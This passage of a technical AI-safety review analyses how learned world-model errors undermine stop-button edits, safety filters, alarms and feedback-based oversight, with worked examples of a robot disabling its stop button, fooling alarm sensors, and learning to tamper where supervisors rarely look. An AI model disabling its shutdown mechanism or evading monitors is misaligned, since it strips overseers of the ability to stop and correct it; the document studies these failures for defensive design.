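Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, measured how much coverage matters. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks. On ten tasks it had never seen, its predicted video was further from the truth than a frozen copy of the last frame, by 12.4 decibels on a standard measure of image quality. They then trained it further on 50 runs per task and used it for planning, which they scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The result depended heavily on who had chosen the actions in those runs:

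| Source of the 50 runs per task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| People, or an expert policy | 0.36 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| An agent that did nothing | 0.16 |
| (For comparison: acting at random, with no model) | 0.12 |

Pressing the stop button produces only runs in which the agent does nothing. Hansen and Wang leave open whether their findings extend to much larger models or real robots.

Even in familiar situations, the average error per step can be misleading. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) tested three published families of world models on 26 Atari games and found that errors in the predicted total reward concentrate at the few steps where the player earns a reward or the game ends. In one 60-step prediction of the game Seaquest, correcting three steps around a reward removed almost all of the error, while correcting three random steps removed little. The step where the robot's stop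 button is pressed is of this kind, because it ends the run.

### What training controls

Most learning methods don't minimise e directly. As Jiang explains, theorists usually assume a learner that maximises the probability of the recorded next states. With enough data, this makes the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) small. KL measures how much worse L predicts the next state than S would. A standard inequality gives e ≤ √(KL / 2), so guaranteeing that e is at most 0.1 per cent in this way requires a KL of at most 0.000002.

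Many designers instead minimise the squared difference between the predicted and the real image. Jiang points out that this does not ensure a small e without further assumptions. In a camera image of the warehouse, the lamp that shows whether the stop button is down might be only a few pixels, so predicting it wrongly would add little to the squared difference.

Some designers judge a model only by how well it predicts rewards over several steps, a measure that researchers informally call the "MuZero loss" after a game-playing program. A false model can score better on this measure than the true one. In an example adapted from Jiang, the agent starts at random in one of two rooms. In one room, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The true model simulates one of the rooms, often the wrong one, so its average squared error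 is 1/2. A false model with a single room, where either lever gives 0.5, has an error of only 1/4, however much data there is. Its estimate of the best policy's reward is 0.5, but that policy actually earns 1.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) gives an early example of how errors can compound when a planner feeds a model's predictions back into it. In a simple game, a spaceship shoots at targets whose bullseyes move back and forth. The model receives only the current image, so it can't predict which way a centred bullseye will move, but it can predict everything else perfectly. When it first gets a bullseye wrong, it produces an image that the real game would never show. It was not trained on such images, so it makes more mistakes, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model made the same mistakes on real images but recovered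 from them and was useful for planning, so a test of single steps on real images would not have distinguished the two models.

Talvitie's remedy is to train the model to predict the real next state from its own flawed predictions. This works best where nothing happens by chance. If the outcome is a coin toss, even a perfect model incurs a penalty whenever its simulated coin lands differently from the real one.

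### How planning selects errors

The calculations so far assume a policy fixed in advance. A planner chooses its policy by comparing L's predictions, so it tends to pick plans that L overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and L's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 too high on average. With 10 plans it would be about 1.5 too high, and with 10,000 about 3.9, so the overestimate grows as the planner compares more plans.

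The planner also tends to pick plans in unfamiliar areas, where the model's errors vary more. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans use well-known aisles, where the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10 use aisles with little data, where the standard deviation is 1. If all 100 plans are equally good, the planner picks one of the 10 more than 99 per cent of the time. Even if each of the 10 is actually worse by 1, it still picks one of them about two times in three.

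*CriticJEPA* (2026) compares this to adversarial examples, inputs that fool an image classifier because someone has searched for its errors. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how it happens in planners that repeatedly adjust their actions to raise the predicted score. The adjustments push the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large, and even small errors accumulate as the plan continues. *Second Thoughts* (2026) also warns that searching many alternatives can favour prediction errors. Its method accepts a planned action only if the predicted advantage exceeds the usual variation in the agent's results.

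A related test checks whether a model can identify the action that led to a known result. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) used 10,000 recorded steps per environment and searched near each real action for one whose predicted outcome matched the recorded next state better. It found such actions at substantial rates in several of the settings tested. A planner using the model to reach that state would then choose such an action over the one known to work.

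It is less clear how much planners exploit such errors in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received. All of them overestimated their return by about 2, partly because of how the designers had fitted the value estimates. A gradient-based planner did not exploit the model's errors noticeably more than one that samples plans at random. Similar plans also tend to share errors, so 100 of them may behave more like 10 independent plans.

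Holtman's car-factory simulations could not have revealed this problem, because he gave the agent a predictor that he calls "all-knowing and perfect". They test the logic of the compensating term, and a planner with a learned model needs a separate test. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe, because the model's errors do harm through the decisions a planner bases on them.

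### Whether capable agents must have accurate models

One reply to all this is that a highly capable agent must already have an accurate model, since it could not succeed without one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this claim. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, possibly with alternatives, such as repairing a machine step by step or else finding an engineer. The theorem has these conditions:

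- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Its rules never change, and there is a way to get from any state to any other.
- The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose among them at random.
- For every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices alone then determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

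√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof treats these choices as bets. Suppose a robot's first action commits it to a bet on whether an aisle will be blocked more than r times in n tries, and the robot succeeds if it bets correctly. The value of r at which the robot switches its bet gives a rough estimate of how likely the aisle is to be blocked.

The error limit is loose for safety purposes. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals may still be wrong by 7.5 percentage points, and guaranteeing an error of 0.1 points requires more than 555,000 sub-goals. If an event has a probability of 0.1 per cent, the error at 101 sub-goals can be 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may not need to learn such rare transitions. The error shrinks faster for a nearly flawless agent, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. In tests with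 20 states, their method also recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the conditions are sometimes stricter than necessary.

At great depth, no realistic agent meets the last condition. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any non-optimal agent that chooses by a fixed rule from the present state and the goal eventually falls below any success rate set in advance as goals get longer. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. In their comparison at 100 sub-goals, this lowers the error limit from 5.31 to 0.67 per cent. In a maze with 625 positions, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when the task led through uncertified ones. The procedure needs a trusted value of the true probability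 to start from, and it guarantees nothing about uncertified transitions.

The theorem guarantees little about edited planning worlds. A stop button that permanently halts the robot breaks the condition that every state be reachable from every other. If people restart the robot later, the condition may hold. But no goal in the real warehouse depends on how the robot would drive while the button is down, so success at real goals is no evidence about how accurately L models that driving.

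The theorem covers new goals in the same world, but an edit also changes the world. Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments than with new goals. If two things always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this once a designer cuts the link between them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt covers changed environments. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it, an agent that does nearly as well as possible across a family of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. To rely on that result, operators would have to show that the robot performs well in warehouses where the button really is disconnected, which is the experiment the edit was meant to avoid.

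The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings. It also gives a case where a stricter version of the result fails. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best behaviour doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from that behaviour.

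A variant of the theorem may be more useful for checking an edit. If the agent does nearly as well as possible *by its own model's standard*, the same procedure recovers that model, including its errors. Operators who can't read L directly could in principle use the procedure to look for a remaining dependence.

### Planning only a few steps ahead

With a short planning horizon, errors have fewer steps to build up. With an e of 0.1 per cent, ten steps add at most 1 percentage point to the chance of harm. In the extreme case, the agent aims only at the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal, so it does not need a world model.

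A short horizon can also remove an incentive. In Holtman's first example of an edit, the planning world simply ends after N steps. Suppose that this is the robot's only edit, so that a press still stops it in the planning world:

| Steps planned ahead | Driving straight | Disabling the button | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0 | 0 | no reason to go anywhere |
| 10 or 11 | 4.19 | 0 | drives straight |
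| 12 or more | 4.19 | 5.40 | disables the button |

With a horizon of 10 or 11 steps, the direct route scores 4.19 higher than the detour, because the detour reaches the goal only after the planning world has ended. But the agent rebuilds its planning world at every step, so the horizon keeps moving forward. Suppose the horizon is 11 and the robot drives one step towards the goal. If the button is still two steps out of the way, the detour now takes 11 steps and fits within the horizon. The remaining chance of a press is well above 9.75 per cent, so the robot disables the button after all.

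The designer could end the planning world at step 11 of the run, regardless of where the robot is. This closes the gap, but a two-step delay then leaves too little time to reach the goal, so the robot has no reason to continue. It also makes L's step counts critical, because a robot with an 11-step horizon disables the button at the start if L underestimates the detour by one step.

A shorter plan also misses more of the delayed effects of the robot's actions. If an action at step 1 makes a vase fall at step 12, an 11-step plan carries no penalty for it. Talvitie's performance bounds contain the same trade-off. As the number of simulated steps increases, one term grows because the model's errors add up, and another shrinks because the plan leaves out less reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an equal reward at every step, 60 per cent of the total value comes after the first 10 steps,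 8 per cent after the first 50 and 0.6 per cent after the first 100.

Designers often fill this gap with a learned estimate of everything that happens after the last planned step. If that estimate gives a high value to states in which the button no longer works, a robot that plans 10 steps ahead can have the same reason to tamper as one that plans 100. The estimate also has its own errors. The planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* used one, and their optimism was 2.05 to 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. Optimism was thus only about 15 per cent lower at 10 steps, though the two sets of runs used partly different models. A shorter plan depends more heavily on the estimate, because the estimate is discounted over fewer steps.

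## Finding out whether a failure would be noticed

The calculations above assume the size of L's error is known. In practice, operators don't know it and have to rely on warning signals. A signal can reveal an error in L only if it comes from comparing L with something that doesn't contain the same error.

### What each signal compares

The most common signal is *ensemble disagreement*. Designers train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how far their predictions differ. The models learn the same thing where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) uses disagreement to keep a robot away from situations its model doesn't cover. The signal compares the models only with one another, so it misses any mistake they share.

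A *self-consistency* score measures how closely the estimated value of the present state matches the value calculated from the present step and the estimated value of the next state. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, but they can match even when the world model behind them is inaccurate.

*Prediction error* compares the next state L predicted with the state the sensors then measure. It is the only one of the three that compares L's output with an observation of the real world.

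A narrower version compares only predicted and received rewards, and it can miss large errors about what actions do. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) examined five released sizes of one world model on a simulated running task. Sizes with larger errors about the effects of actions tended to score lower on the task (rank correlation −0.90), but reward-prediction error was small and almost the same across all five. The largest was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting the effects of actions, and its score collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can predict rewards well and still be useless for planning.

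### A car on a slippery patch

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compared the three main signals in *safety filters*, which check each action a robot's ordinary policy proposes. A filter estimates the safety value of the state the action would lead to. This value is the smallest distance from failure the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable. The filter allows the action if the value is above a threshold, and otherwise substitutes the safest action it can find. These filters learn their safety values from runs generated by a world model, so they inherit its errors.

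In the simplest test, a simulated car drives among obstacles. The world model learned from 1,500 runs on normal ground, but the test ground has a slippery zone where the car travels 1.5 times as fast. The car enters the zone at step 10.

- Ensemble disagreement stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score over the whole area showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone.
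- The self-consistency score stayed at zero for several steps, because the estimates implied that the car was getting safer. The car crashed with this filter too.
- Prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter that used it steered the car away.

Every model in the ensemble had learned from slip-free runs, so they all predicted the same wrong speed. The value estimates came from imagined runs in which the car never slipped, so comparing them could not reveal the slip either.

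### Turning prediction error into caution

The filter that avoided the crash uses *adaptive conformal inference*, a method that sets an error range from past errors and keeps adjusting it. The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*. At every step, the filter measures the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image. It then sets a radius that covers a certain share of the distances recorded so far.

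In the robot-arm study described below, the target is for 20 per cent of errors to fall outside the radius. When an error falls outside it (a miss), the filter lowers its working miss rate by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, which enlarges the next radius. When an error falls inside it, the filter raises the rate by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. One miss therefore offsets four errors inside the radius, so the adjustments balance when one step in five is a miss.

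The filter next scores the proposed action by the lowest safety value among all latent states within that radius of L's prediction. When L has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. Calibration runs set a cap on the radius, which keeps the search away from latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The radius starts at the cap because the filter has not yet recorded any errors.

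Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds this capped radius. With the robot-arm settings, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the share of such steps in a run of T steps is no more than

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

The 0.2 is the target, the 0.1 comes from the calibration of the cap, and the last term covers the time the method needs to adjust. The limit is 47 per cent for 100 steps and about 32 per cent for 1,000. The case for the method depends on its experiments, because the theorem permits large errors on nearly half the steps of a 100-step run, possibly including every step near an obstacle. The theorem also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which would not be true on a slippery floor.

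### The robot arm and the tomato

In a larger simulation, a robot arm has to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. A filter that doesn't adapt intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. With the model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others.

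Cao and Bansal then made the model worse by halving or doubling the time each of its steps represents and by feeding it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter still completed the task most often, but the ensemble filter had the fewest failures. The ensemble filter treated unfamiliar states as unsafe and met them constantly, so it kept switching to the safety policy until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suggest that models in an ensemble disagree more readily here than in the car example because the scene has more objects and contacts. The ensemble filter did better in this test for an operator who can accept a stalled robot but not a broken vase.

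In the hardware tests, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed runs in each of three conditions, then replayed all 120 runs under each of four filters. In familiar conditions, every filter rescued a significant number of runs that would otherwise have failed. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, only Cao and Bansal's filter and the ensemble filter still rescued many. When the camera images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the best rival filter made half as many rescues as Cao and Bansal's. The old images looked normal, which is probably why the ensemble didn't react. Because the arm replayed fixed movements, the ensemble filter couldn't stall as it had in the simulation.

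These comparisons somewhat favour prediction error, because delaying the images or changing the model's time step creates exactly the mismatch between prediction and observation that this signal measures. Cao and Bansal also list limits of their filter. It reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It needs about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. If the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres, the filter's own interventions take the robot outside the conditions that the theorem assumes.

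The observed latent state used in the comparison also depends partly on the model, because a learned encoder infers it from the image and the previous prediction. If the encoder leaves out the small lamp that shows whether the stop button is down, the comparison shows no error when the model predicts the lamp wrongly.

### When disagreement falls as the error grows

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect more cases like the slippery car in models that predict latent states. They trained the type of model used in Dreamer, a widely used family of planning agents, on four simulated control tasks. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, then ran the same actions in the simulator.

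A model that works directly with body positions became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and its ensemble's disagreement rose with its error. The latent models instead drifted back towards states that were common in training. Their disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar starts, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. Their imagined runs also had higher rewards than the same actions produced in the simulator, probably because the familiar states came from a well-trained agent.

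Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the drift itself as qualitative. It comes partly from two-dimensional projections of the latent states, and they have no formal account of the mechanism. But if the effect is general, it matters for the delivery robot. A planned run in which the robot drives on after a press starts in an unfamiliar state. In the nearest familiar states, the robot either stands still with the button down or drives with the button up. An imagined run that drifts to the standing-still state contains a remaining dependence, and disagreement would be low whichever of the two states the run drifts to.

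Results from other models are mixed. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a simulated driving agent whose model lost track of obstacles as it imagined ahead. Without the obstacles' coordinates, the agent avoided none of them, and ensemble disagreement detected them no better than chance (0.52, where guessing scores 0.5). Vakalis found that disagreement ranks errors well only near the training data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that in one robotic world model, disagreement identified the imagined runs that were going wrong. This held even among predictions equally far ahead, where the weakest correlation was 0.58.

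A good ranking helps decide which plans to inspect first, but an alarm also requires someone to set a threshold that suits situations the model wasn't trained on.

### The part of the planning world that nobody observes

In all these experiments, the researchers could run the real system or a simulator and observe the result. They could not do this for the edited part of a planning world, which has no real counterpart. After a real press, L predicts that the robot will stand still, and it does. The prediction error is therefore zero whether L contains no remaining dependence or a complete one. The difference would show only if a robot kept driving with the button down. The signal that worked for the car therefore can't be computed where it is required for the stop-button guarantee.

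Error ranges based on the actions a robot takes can be badly wrong for the actions it does not take. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (Qiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the method that Cao and Bansal use, whose guarantee covers the outcomes that occur, averaged over the actions chosen. In one example, where the rarest action can have a probability as low as 0.1 per cent, a range meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes contains only about 42 per cent of those that the worst-covered action would have had. Average coverage of the observed outcomes can still stay at 90 per cent.

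Their remedy is to weight each observed miss by 1 divided by the probability of the action taken, so a miss after an action with a probability of 1 per cent counts 100 times. This works but needs a lot of data. If an action always has a probability of at least 1 per cent, 20,000 steps provide about as much information about it as 200 direct trials. The remedy fails for driving on after a press, because the probability of that action is zero and the weight is therefore undefined.

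Other methods need the same condition, which statisticians call *overlap*. Every action in question must have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) guarantees its ranges in randomised experiments, where the experimenter can ensure overlap. *Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) states the condition for the method it builds on. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (2023) proves for its own setting that without overlap, every estimation method has some case in which its error never shrinks, however much data is collected. Observation can provide the missing comparison only through live tests with the button disconnected.

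A cruder monitor would compare the score that the robot predicts for its plan with the score it actually gets. In the constructed example, where q is the probability, according to L, that a press still stops the robot in the planning world, this comparison is misleading:

| q | Predicted score of the chosen plan | Real average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.99 | 4.19 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 5.45 | 4.19 | 1.26 |
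| 0.35 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 0 |

The gap between predictions and results is largest when the edit works perfectly, because the planning world is supposed to leave out the runs that people stop. The gap closes when the robot starts to disable its button. An operator who tuned the system to make predictions match results would therefore remove the safeguard. Comparing predictions with results is misleading for Hudson's critic in the same way. If the critic wrongly counts stopped runs as zeros, its predictions match the average in the record, while a correct critic appears too optimistic.

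Ensemble disagreement can at least be calculated for the edited part, and it might catch a remaining dependence if some of the models learned one and others didn't. If each of five models has an independent 50 per cent chance of learning the dependence, all five learn it 3 per cent of the time. If the training method favours this mistake, so that each model has a 90 per cent chance, all five learn it 59 per cent of the time. The second case seems more realistic whenever the mistake is likely at all, because the models usually have the same data, design and training method.

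Two checks can test the hypothetical part, because neither needs an observation. An operator can query L about what happens to a robot that keeps driving with the button pressed, since the edit itself determines the right answer. The self-consistency score, which was useless for the car, is suitable for testing a compensating payment, because the payment has to be consistent but not accurate. No such check exists for how workers would react to a press that does nothing.

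### Alarms that read the same model

Holtman adds automatic alarms to his agents, and several of them use values calculated in the planning world. One of these, the predicted-score limit mentioned earlier, stops the agent if the best plan's expected total reward exceeds a preset maximum. He treats this total as a measure of power, meaning the ability to achieve goals, whether it comes from intelligence, resources or anything else. The limit is meant to stop an agent whose abilities grow faster than people can respond. It also stops one that discovers how to give itself enormous rewards.

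The limit works well against deliberate power-seeking because the planner picks a plan when L predicts a high score for it, and the same prediction triggers the switch. If L's prediction is too high, the agent stops unnecessarily, which is usually safe. A prediction that is too low gives the agent less reason to choose the plan. The limit doesn't catch an agent that gains power as a by-product, or only after the last step it plans for. The limit must also fit the other safeguards. Holtman's cap on rewards already holds every plan's value to 100,000 or less, so a limit above that never triggers.

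The limit doesn't help detect a failure in the delivery robot. The value of a normal run rises from 5.99 at the start to 9.50 one step from the goal, so the limit has to be above 9.50. A remaining dependence lowers the best predicted score from 5.99 to 5.40, as would moving the goal two steps further away.

Holtman proposes a *honeypot* to expose a tampering agent. A clever agent might find a way to fool the alarm sensors around its computer and so avoid the penalty for a breach. The honeypot is another guarded zone, containing a button that gives a larger reward than any tampering could. The penalty for breaching this zone is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalty for breaching the other zones. An agent that can fool the sensors should therefore do so at the honeypot first, and pressing the button there shuts the agent down. The planning world doesn't include this shutdown,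 so the agent has no reason to prevent it.

Take the earlier figures, in which tampering gains at most 100,000 and a detected breach costs 20 million, and let the honeypot pay 150,000 and its penalty be 1 million (both constructed). Ignoring the effort of getting there:

| Target | Most it can pay | Penalty if detected | Worth trying if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 150,000 | 1,000,000 | 15% |
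| The agent's computer | 100,000 | 20,000,000 | 0.5% |

If a trick has a 5 per cent chance of detection at both the honeypot and the agent's own computer, the agent goes for the honeypot. Even at 0.1 per cent, the honeypot offers the agent more reward. The press is a real event, so people see it before the agent reaches anything important.

This works only if L assigns similar chances of detection to the two sets of sensors. If L gives a 20 per cent chance of detection at the honeypot but mistakenly gives 0.4 per cent at the computer, the agent tampers with the computer and never touches the honeypot. Using identical sensors makes such an error less likely. The honeypot also can't catch accidents, such as the robot that cuts the cable of its stop button, because an agent that isn't trying to get past the sensors has no reason to use a trick.

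Holtman also suggests adding up the predicted chances of a breach or a honeypot press from step 50 to step 500, and warning people when the total gets too high. This could give notice before anything happens, but it depends on long-range predictions. With an error of 0.1 per cent per step, the predicted chance of a breach by step 500 can be off by up to 39 percentage points. If L doesn't predict a breach at all, the total stays at zero.

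In engineering, a *common-mode failure* occurs when one fault disables both a system and its backup. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen when a predictor and its evaluator share data or internal representations, and note that a model used as a judge is useful only to the extent that it is independent of what it judges. An alarm that relies on L adds protection against bad plans whose outcomes L predicts correctly, but little against errors in L itself.

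### How each design fails

Weak signals of model error are a bigger problem when a planner's choice can change abruptly. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small model error can reverse a choice. In its example, one action succeeds half the time and another succeeds slightly less often, but the model puts the second action's success rate slightly above half. If the second action's true rate is 49.5 per cent and the model's is 50.5, the planner chooses the worse action immediately, but it takes about 10,000 trials of that action for the difference between the two rates to reach two standard errors.

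The table assumes that overseers watch the robot's routes, scores and prediction errors, and the disagreement within an ensemble. The last column gives any further check that would expose the failure in time.

| Design and its error | Gradual or abrupt | Silent or visible |
|---|---|---|
| Planning world ends early; L underestimates the length of a detour | Abrupt: tampering pays as soon as the detour seems to fit | Mostly visible: the way to the button is ordinary driving, so prediction errors show up there |
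| Stop-button edit; remaining dependence | Abrupt: every press works up to the threshold and none above it | Silent: all real predictions stay correct. Querying L with the button down can expose it |
| Stop-button edit; wrong prediction of how people react to a failed press | Abrupt: the robot switches to an empty aisle | Silent: no failed press occurs in normal service |
| Input-terminal edit; L credits the terminal's screen with effects on output | Abrupt: the agent turns to the terminal once that scores higher than its work | Silent: the screen and the output do change together in the record |
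| Compensating payment; two estimates disagree | Abrupt: the robot disables the button or presses it once the payment passes a limit | Silent in its routes. Comparing the payment with the planner's value exposes it |
| Hudson's transformed goal; error in the critic | Abrupt: the ranking of two routes reverses | Silent: a critic trained on stopped runs matches the average record |
| Side-effect penalty; L expects a vase to fall anyway | Abrupt for each vase | Visible: the vase keeps standing although L predicts a fall |
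| Side-effect penalty; random errors in L | Gradual in the penalty, abrupt when the robot stops moving | Visible: the robot does less work, and no damage follows |
| Oracle with real erasures; inaccurate answers | Gradual: the answers get worse as the model does | Visible but slow: each hidden answer provides one test |
| Oracle with blank screens only in the planning world; wrong prediction of what people do without an answer | Gradual, for the same reason | Silent: no blank screen ever appears in the record |
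| Limit on predicted power; L underestimates the agent's power | Abrupt: the switch either trips or doesn't | Silent: the alarm and the planner read the same number |
| Honeypot; L underestimates the sensors around the computer | Abrupt: tampering begins once it seems to pay | Visible if L makes the same error about the honeypot's sensors, silent if it doesn't |

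## Judging the alternative: oversight by feedback

Most of the silent failures listed above concern events that never happen in normal operation, such as a robot continuing to drive while its stop button is pressed. Feedback-driven oversight depends on evaluators noticing bad behaviour and judging it correctly, not on predictions about such events.

### How the loop works

In oversight by feedback, an evaluator judges the agent's acts, and a training program then makes the acts judged good more likely and those judged bad less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT. The company gives a language model a prompt, rates its responses using a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

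People can't rate every response, so designers usually put a learned *reward model* between the people and the agent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the standard method. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model then learns a score r for each response, so that the following formula matches their choices:

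P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

This loop can correct errors that nobody foresaw. Suppose the delivery robot starts taking the 12-step route through the empty aisle because L predicts that workers will get in its way after a failed press. A supervisor who sees the robot keeping away from people can give those runs low ratings, and the robot will then take the direct route more often. Nobody has to find out what L got wrong, or even know that the robot has a world model.

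### Four evaluator faults

A supervisor's judgments can themselves be wrong in several ways, and collecting more of them helps with only one.

| Fault | Example in the warehouse | Effect of more labels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | A supervisor sometimes ticks the wrong box | The mistakes average out |
| Systematic bias | All supervisors favour runs that reach the goal, and runs with a disabled button always do | The robot learns the bias more exactly |
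| Blind spot | No camera shows the stop button's cable, so a run that cuts it looks normal | None: good and bad runs get the same labels |
| Influence by the agent | The robot learns to tamper where people rarely look | The labels become more misleading as the robot learns |

If b is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of a single grade, the typical error of an average of n independent grades is

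√(b² + σ²/n)

*HERO* (2026) splits the error of model evaluations into the same two parts, squared bias and variance. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the average of n yes-or-no labels as p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability that a label is "yes". Collecting more labels reduces the variance but not the squared bias.

To see what this does to the robot, suppose supervisors ought to grade the direct route 5.99 and the detour to disable the button 5.40, the values from the edited planning world. Single grades have a standard deviation of 2. In the biased case, supervisors also overrate the detour by 1 on average. (All of this is constructed.)

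| Grades per route | Typical error, no bias | Chance of ranking the detour first | Typical error for the detour, with bias | Chance of ranking it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 26% | 1.18 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2% | 1.02 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | almost 0 | 1.00 | almost 100% |

Collecting more grades eventually produces the right ranking if the evaluators' bias is smaller than the margin of 0.58, but makes the wrong ranking more certain if the bias is larger. The margin therefore protects against biased evaluators in the same way it protects against an inaccurate L.

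Even random mistakes average out only if they are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many graders' judgments in the same direction. They have no data on this yet, but if the errors of any two graders had a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 graders would provide only as much information as 10 independent ones. A persistent shift in one direction is worse, because it adds to b and averaging does not reduce it.

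An automated grader may have no random error, so asking it again would produce the same mistake. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates such a grader, whose reward points in a slightly different direction from the true one, alongside human annotators who judge by the true reward plus noise.

The formula treats b as a fixed number, which is too optimistic when the agent can influence its evaluators. An agent that trains against a learned reward model will move towards whatever that model overrates, much as a planner picks plans that L overestimates. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that too much of this training can lower human ratings of quality. Repeated rounds of new feedback reduce the problem, but each round helps less.

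### How long a bad act goes uncorrected

If a supervisor notices each bad act independently with probability 0.3, the chance that the first k acts all go unnoticed is 0.7ᵏ. On average, it takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, acts for the supervisor to notice one. The supervisor notices at least one of the first two about half the time, but misses all of the first ten in 3 per cent of cases. If the probability is 0.01, the average rises to 100 acts. If it is zero, as with the cut cable, the supervisor never notices and the loop never corrects the act.

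A delay of three acts may be cheap when people can repair the damage. But suppose each bad act also has a probability h of causing harm that nobody can undo, and p is the probability that the supervisor notices the act. The chance of irreversible harm by the time of the first notice is h / (h + p − hp). With h at 10 per cent:

| Chance of noticing each act | First act noticed, on average | Chance of irreversible harm by then |
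|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 0.03 | 33 | 79% |
| 0 | never | certain in the long run |

Even with perfect attention, the 10 per cent remains, because people judge the act after it happens. The table also assumes that the correction takes effect at once. If the robot makes 20 runs a day and the engineers retrain it a week later, it makes another 140 runs in the meantime. At a 1 per cent chance of irreversible harm per run, the chance of at least one such harm that week is about 76 per cent. People can avoid the wait by pressing the stop button as soon as they notice a problem, unless the robot has disabled it.

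The penalty also has less effect if people only sometimes notice that the robot has disabled the button. For the unedited robot, disabling the button is worth 1.21 more than driving straight. If people notice 30 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be above 1.21 / 0.3, or about 4.04, to deter it. If the designers set the penalty at 6, the expected penalty is 1.8, which is more than 1.21, so the robot drives straight.

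Now suppose that one extra step lets the robot tamper at a spot where people notice only 10 per cent of the time. That route takes 13 steps and is worth 5.13, or 4.53 after an expected penalty of 0.6. Driving straight is worth 4.19, so the penalty trains the robot to tamper where people rarely notice. The supervisors would see fewer cases of tampering and might conclude that the training had worked.

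### How often automated graders are wrong

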